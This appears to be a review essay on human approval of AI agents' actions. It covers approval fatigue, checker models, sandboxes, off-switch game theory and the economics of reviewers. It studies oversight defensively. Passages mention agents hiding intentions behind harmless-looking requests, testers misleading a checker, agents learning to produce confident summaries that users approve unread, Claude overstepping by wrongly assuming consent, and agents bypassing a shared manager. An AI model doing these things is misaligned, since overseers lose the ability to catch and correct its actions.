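Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by gradually destroying the abilities needed to oversee agents. The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automatic system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when the system fails. The operator is also left with only the rare and difficult cases.

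The paper states a position and reports no new experiment. The studies above support its claim that people's attention fades while they supervise an agent. The evidence is weaker for its second claim, that people lose their skills over months or years. For this, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into older kinds of automation, on developers who report feeling distant from code they must review, and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Writing essays is very different from approving commands, and none of this evidence comes from testing the same people's ability to catch an agent's errors before and after a year of supervising one.

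The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues bears indirectly on the second claim. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, so losing programming skill would probably make someone a worse reviewer. But frequent users of agents did no worse than people who rarely used them. This is weak evidence against rapid decay, because 36 participants are too few to reveal a modest effect and better programmers may use agents more. One person interviewed for the same research did, however, say that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

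If skills do decay, it is more likely because people do less of the work themselves than because they approve requests. A developer who programs without help two days a week might keep their skills while supervising an agent the other three. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that employers have people regularly do their underlying task without AI.

One argument is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new users do, and they seem to be adapting already.

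Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if a developer trains an agent by treating each approval as a sign of good work, a tired user's click will reward the agent as much as a careful user's. The agent could then learn to write confident summaries that people approve without reading. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and give no case in which it has happened. A company can guard against it by not counting quick approvals as success.

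The most useful proposal is probably to plant known errors among an agent's requests and see whether the reviewer notices. An employer would learn what share of errors its reviewers catch, which almost nobody knows, and could give a tired reviewer a break. But the employer could also use the results to punish reviewers, and those who expect this may refuse good requests to look vigilant.

### Fewer requests

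Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that besides answering an agent's requests for permission, developers set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Each of these four practices can replace some approvals.

The simplest change is to ask only about actions that are hard to undo or could do a lot of damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then lets low-risk actions through and sends the rest to a person. Singapore's official framework for agents similarly calls for human approval of irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has singled out.

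This approach depends on sorting actions correctly, but the same deletion can be trivial in a test copy and disastrous in a live database. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their consequences, a rule against one kind of action failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Sorting actions one at a time would also miss the raw invoice rows in report.csv. Salerno and colleagues want each request to state whether the action can be reversed, which would at least help the user notice when the software has sorted the action wrongly.

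Many experts accept that people cannot approve every step of a long task, and they want to relax the rules as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable if somebody has checked the agent's work, but unsafe if the only proof is a long run of approvals, since people may have given them out of fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues point out. A good record with test databases is also weak evidence of how the agent will treat a live one.

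A person can instead approve a plan. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also easier to judge, because they describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do and come before anyone has put effort into the work. However, the agent may depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Approving a plan works better if the software stops the agent when it attempts something not in the plan.

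Users can also set limits in advance (pre-authorisation). Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these. People who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data blocked 39.6% (97 out of 245).

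The rules did badly mainly because people rarely chose firm ones. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two thirds of the time, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action individually. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. Yan also added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed. Some of the "overreach" was probably welcome, since all 31 people whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight said yes. The "never" rules did work as intended, blocking 31 unwanted actions without anyone having to pay attention.

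### Letting a second model check the first

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions have started in a mode where a second model checks the agent's actions. Reading files and editing the project need no check. For commands, web requests and most other actions, the checker receives what the user wrote and the action the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. If the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for permission.

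This checker blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. It missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both the checker and the tester to approve would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. People might do better if they saw only the few requests the checker was unsure about, because they would be less tired.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far, the checker missed 17%. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. These cases are probably a better guide than planted commands, since an agent that misreads its instructions rarely does anything so obviously wrong. Anthropic concedes that the checker may be worse for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes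 to live systems.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how few decisions may be left for a person. Out of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can do little harm. A second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests. The sandbox made review unnecessary for most actions, and it does not depend on a model's judgement.

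OpenAI does not consider its checker a guarantee. Testers misled it into approving commands, and an agent that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the checker does not monitor. A checker built from a similar model may also miss the same problems the agent misses. Sending the difficult cases to a person does not always help either. In one version of Yan's experiment, an automatic checker flagged all seven actions that went too far, but people still approved them 46% of the time.

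Some developers want the AI model itself to respect human control, much like the machines in theoretical work that defer to a person. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Shutdown may come too late, as with any off switch, because an agent can delete a table of payments in less than a second.

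Making the action reversible is often better. The shop's developer could give the agent a copy of the database and let it read, edit and delete there without asking. A checker could review its commands. The agent would then need her approval only twice, once to apply the deletions to the live database and once to send the emails. She would have a list of the records and a fresh backup when approving the deletions, and would see the text and recipients when approving the emails. The software could also hold the emails for ten minutes after she approves them, so she can stop them if she spots a mistake.

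## Calculating when a person's approval is worth its cost

The developer of the online shop would require her approval for only two of her agent's actions, because she could easily undo the others. She could calculate whether an action should need her approval from how often the agent is wrong, how often she would notice, how much harm a mistake does, and what is lost by waiting.

### The off-switch game

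*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Let U be the value of the action to the person, and count switching off as 0. A robot that decides alone will act only if U is positive on average, so it achieves max(E[U], 0), where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. A person who always judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting for her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from letting her decide is

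E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

and it can never be negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person blocks every bad action, so the gain from waiting is 4.

The gain shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, she allows 60% of the good actions and 40% of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, the same as acting at once. If she errs more often than that, the robot should not ask her. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

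Their own model of human error is milder than a flat 40% error rate, since the person errs mostly when little is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when the robot should wait for such a person. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is, waiting is best when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). For a given μ, a robot that is twice as uncertain should therefore tolerate a person four times as erratic.

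The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version she has. Running the right code has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Old code fails harmlessly on the new version, for a payoff of −1, but new code crashes the computer on the old version, for a payoff of −5.

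If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes only if she has the new version, which yields 1 on average. The assistant does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. But if it could tell her which code it had, she would approve exactly the right cases, and asking every time would yield 2. So asking for approval can look less useful than it could be when the request leaves out information the machine has.

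A more basic objection is that the robot asks only if it knows it may be wrong. MIRI's *New paper* summarises Ryan Carey's reply to the original paper. Carey thinks a machine should obey a shutdown command even if its beliefs about what people want are badly mistaken. He would rather rely on one small, verified piece of software than on all of those beliefs being right. This means the machine itself should not estimate how much supervision it needs. An employer can estimate that from records of past errors.

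### Adding the cost of asking

Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* that asking the person has no downside in the original game. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. When asking has a downside, the best robot asks only some of the time.

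A simple rule can include this cost. Compared with letting the machine act alone, approval pays when

p · c · H > (1 − p) · r · B + D

Here p is the chance that the machine's proposal is wrong, c is the catch rate, and H is the harm of a wrong action. r is the share of right proposals the person refuses, B is the benefit of a right action, and D is the loss from delay and from taking up her attention. The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the loss her involvement causes. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) uses much the same terms, with separate penalties for asking, for overseeing and for shutting down a good proposal.

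As an invented example, let p be 0.02, H 100, r 0.01, B 10 and D 0.5. The left side is then 2c, and the right side is 0.098 + 0.5 = 0.598, most of which is delay. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if the person catches more than about 30% of the wrong proposals.

If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, the person has to catch 60% of the errors to justify the wait. At 0.5%, even catching every error doesn't justify it. But if a wrong action does ten times as much harm, catching 3% of errors is enough at the original error rate.

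The numbers can also change during a task. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a script in the wrong place, although its earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing from some code, although it had already inspected that code and the step was there. A supervisor who saw the first mistake could reasonably have raised her estimate of p and checked the agent's later claims more closely, if one error does make another more likely.

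### Defibrillators, aircraft, missiles and agents

The greatest harm from a defibrillator's shock button comes from needed shocks that nobody delivers. In the recordings that Zijlstra and colleagues examined, about 4% of the recommended shocks were wrong, and operators failed to deliver about 3% of all recommended shocks. An untrained rescuer cannot read a heart rhythm, so suppose that c and r are both 3%. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if a needless shock does at least 24 times as much harm as a needed shock does good, even if the delay does no harm. That is very unlikely, since a needed shock can save a life. The length of the delay is uncertain, because the button added 27.7 seconds in the ambulance study, but the untrained students in Aachen were faster with it. The calculation leaves out the safety of bystanders, which the button did little to protect.

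B dominates for the system that pulls fighters away from the ground. An unconscious pilot can't approve anything, so c and r are both 1. Leaving delay aside, requiring approval is then worthwhile only if needless recoveries do more total harm than needed ones do good. If that were true, the Air Force should remove the system, but the system's record of saving pilots suggests it does more good than harm.

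For a machine that launched nuclear missiles on a warning, p · c · H would be far larger than everything else, because p is close to 1 and H is enormous. Even an officer who caught few false alarms would be well worth having. However, the rule compares approval only with automatic launch. If 2.5 false alarms a year reached officers who could order a launch, and the officers caught nine out of ten, they would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every four years. Never launching on a warning would be much safer than launching automatically or with an officer's approval.

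When an AI agent reads a harmless file, H is close to zero, so asking for approval isn't worth the delay. For riskier commands, the catch rate matters. With the illustrative numbers and the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a wrong action would have to cause harm of about 220, not 100, to justify asking. In Yan's experiment, people refused about 60% of the actions that went too far. That rate would be high enough to justify asking, but approval fatigue would probably lower it over a long session.

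The calculation should also count only the errors that other safeguards would miss. If an automatic checker first blocks 89% of the wrong commands, as Anthropic's did in the same study, p falls from 2% to about 0.2%. With the other numbers unchanged, even a perfect reviewer would not justify the delay. Human review would still be worthwhile for the most dangerous actions, because H is much larger for them.

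### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

The rule requires estimates of c and r, and few organisations have measured either. Experiments on people working with AI offer a rough substitute. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

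On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, adding people to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, so people changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. To raise 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who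 are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

These results come from older systems, and they were not uniform. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss was no longer clear when the analysis included only the studies from 2022 and 2023. However, newer AI has not reversed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, since people audited only 30 at each stage.

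Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This fits the argument for asking people only about what they can judge, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Both analyses provide limited evidence about approval, because most participants could change the answer rather than only accept or reject it. They also measure average performance, which can hide rare but severe failures, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns. A reviewer who made ten trivial answers worse but prevented one disaster would score badly in these experiments, even though she would be worth her salary.

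### Why people catch fewer errors as machines improve

As a machine improves, p falls by definition. The catch rate tends to fall too, partly because checking stops being worth the reviewer's effort. Suppose an employer pays a reviewer for each correct result, and a careful check takes effort she values at 1. The check changes the result only when the machine is wrong, so she gains from checking only if the payment is at least 1/p. The payment must be at least 50 if the machine errs 2% of the time, and at least 1,000 if it errs 0.1% of the time.

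Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that no payment scheme that rewards only accuracy can solve this, because the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as p approaches zero. The result builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that a firm might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes a similar trade-off between an AI's quality and its users' effort.

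Choosing a worse machine would seldom reduce errors, though. If a machine errs 2% of the time and a reviewer catches half of the errors, 1% of cases still end in error. A machine that errs 0.2% of the time produces a fifth as many errors without a reviewer. The fall in c is therefore mainly a reason to stop relying on approval.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors among the real cases and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If 5% of the cases contain a planted error and the bonus is 20, a careful check earns 1 on average, however rarely the machine itself is wrong. This works only if reviewers cannot recognise the planted errors, so an employer might reuse the machine's past mistakes. The theory assumes that reviewers work only for money, but many doctors and engineers would check carefully out of professional pride.

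Feedback may help as well. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had scored. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Better checking also takes time. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, but an employer who wants a higher c should expect a higher D.

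Even reviewers who are trying hard tend to overlook rare things. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the targets when targets made up only 10% of the items. A majority vote did not help in that condition, because each reviewer was more likely to miss a target than to catch it. If three reviewers each independently miss 55% of the errors, for example, the majority misses about 57%. Letting any one of them block the action would cut the misses to about 17%, but would nearly triple the refusals of good actions.

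The errors that remain may also be harder to see, because developers tend to remove the obvious ones first. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in an agent's work. When a display showed them the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In terms of the rule, the display lowered D and left c about the same.

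Designers can lower c by accident. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, imagines testers who distrust a targeting system whenever lights flash in a corner of the screen, although the system is right. The designers remove the lights, and the testers agree with the system more often. This reduces wrong refusals, but a series of such changes can produce an operator who accepts whatever appears on the screen.

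### Responsibility, respect and repeated errors

Davidovic argues that if a weapon works better without a person in the loop, safety is no reason to keep the person there. That follows from the rule if "better" accounts for rare disasters. But people also want human control for reasons of responsibility and respect, and the rule has no term for either.

A government could add to the left side the value of having somebody to answer for the result, but it should do so only if that person has the information and time to decide. A claim to respect is harder to add. If a bank owes an applicant a hearing, it cannot justify refusing her one by showing that its other customers would save more time than she would lose. A single total also doesn't show that the bank saves the reviewer's wages while the applicant bears the consequences of a mistake.

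The rule treats each action separately, but thousands of copies of one program can make the same mistake at once. Suppose a faulty update leads 1,000 agents to propose the same harmful deletion, and each user has a 1% chance of noticing. About ten users will refuse, and the other 990 will lose their data. But if the first refusal stops every copy, it prevents most of those losses. That refusal is then worth far more than the H of a single case, so the rule undervalues approval here.

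People do not have to approve every action to get this benefit. If reviewers with the same 1% catch rate independently checked 300 of the proposals before any copy acted, there would be a 95% chance that at least one noticed the problem. A second AI model might check all 1,000, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may still make similar errors.

Several machines can also undermine human control by reacting to one another. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which two agents each manage an advertising campaign and share a manager who can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose it. Either agent would wait for the manager's approval if the other campaign were off. Together, both launch without asking, because each expects a loss if the manager runs only the other campaign. This result comes from a simplified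 game and depends on the agents being able to bypass the manager. A company can prevent this by having separate software hold both campaigns until the manager approves them.
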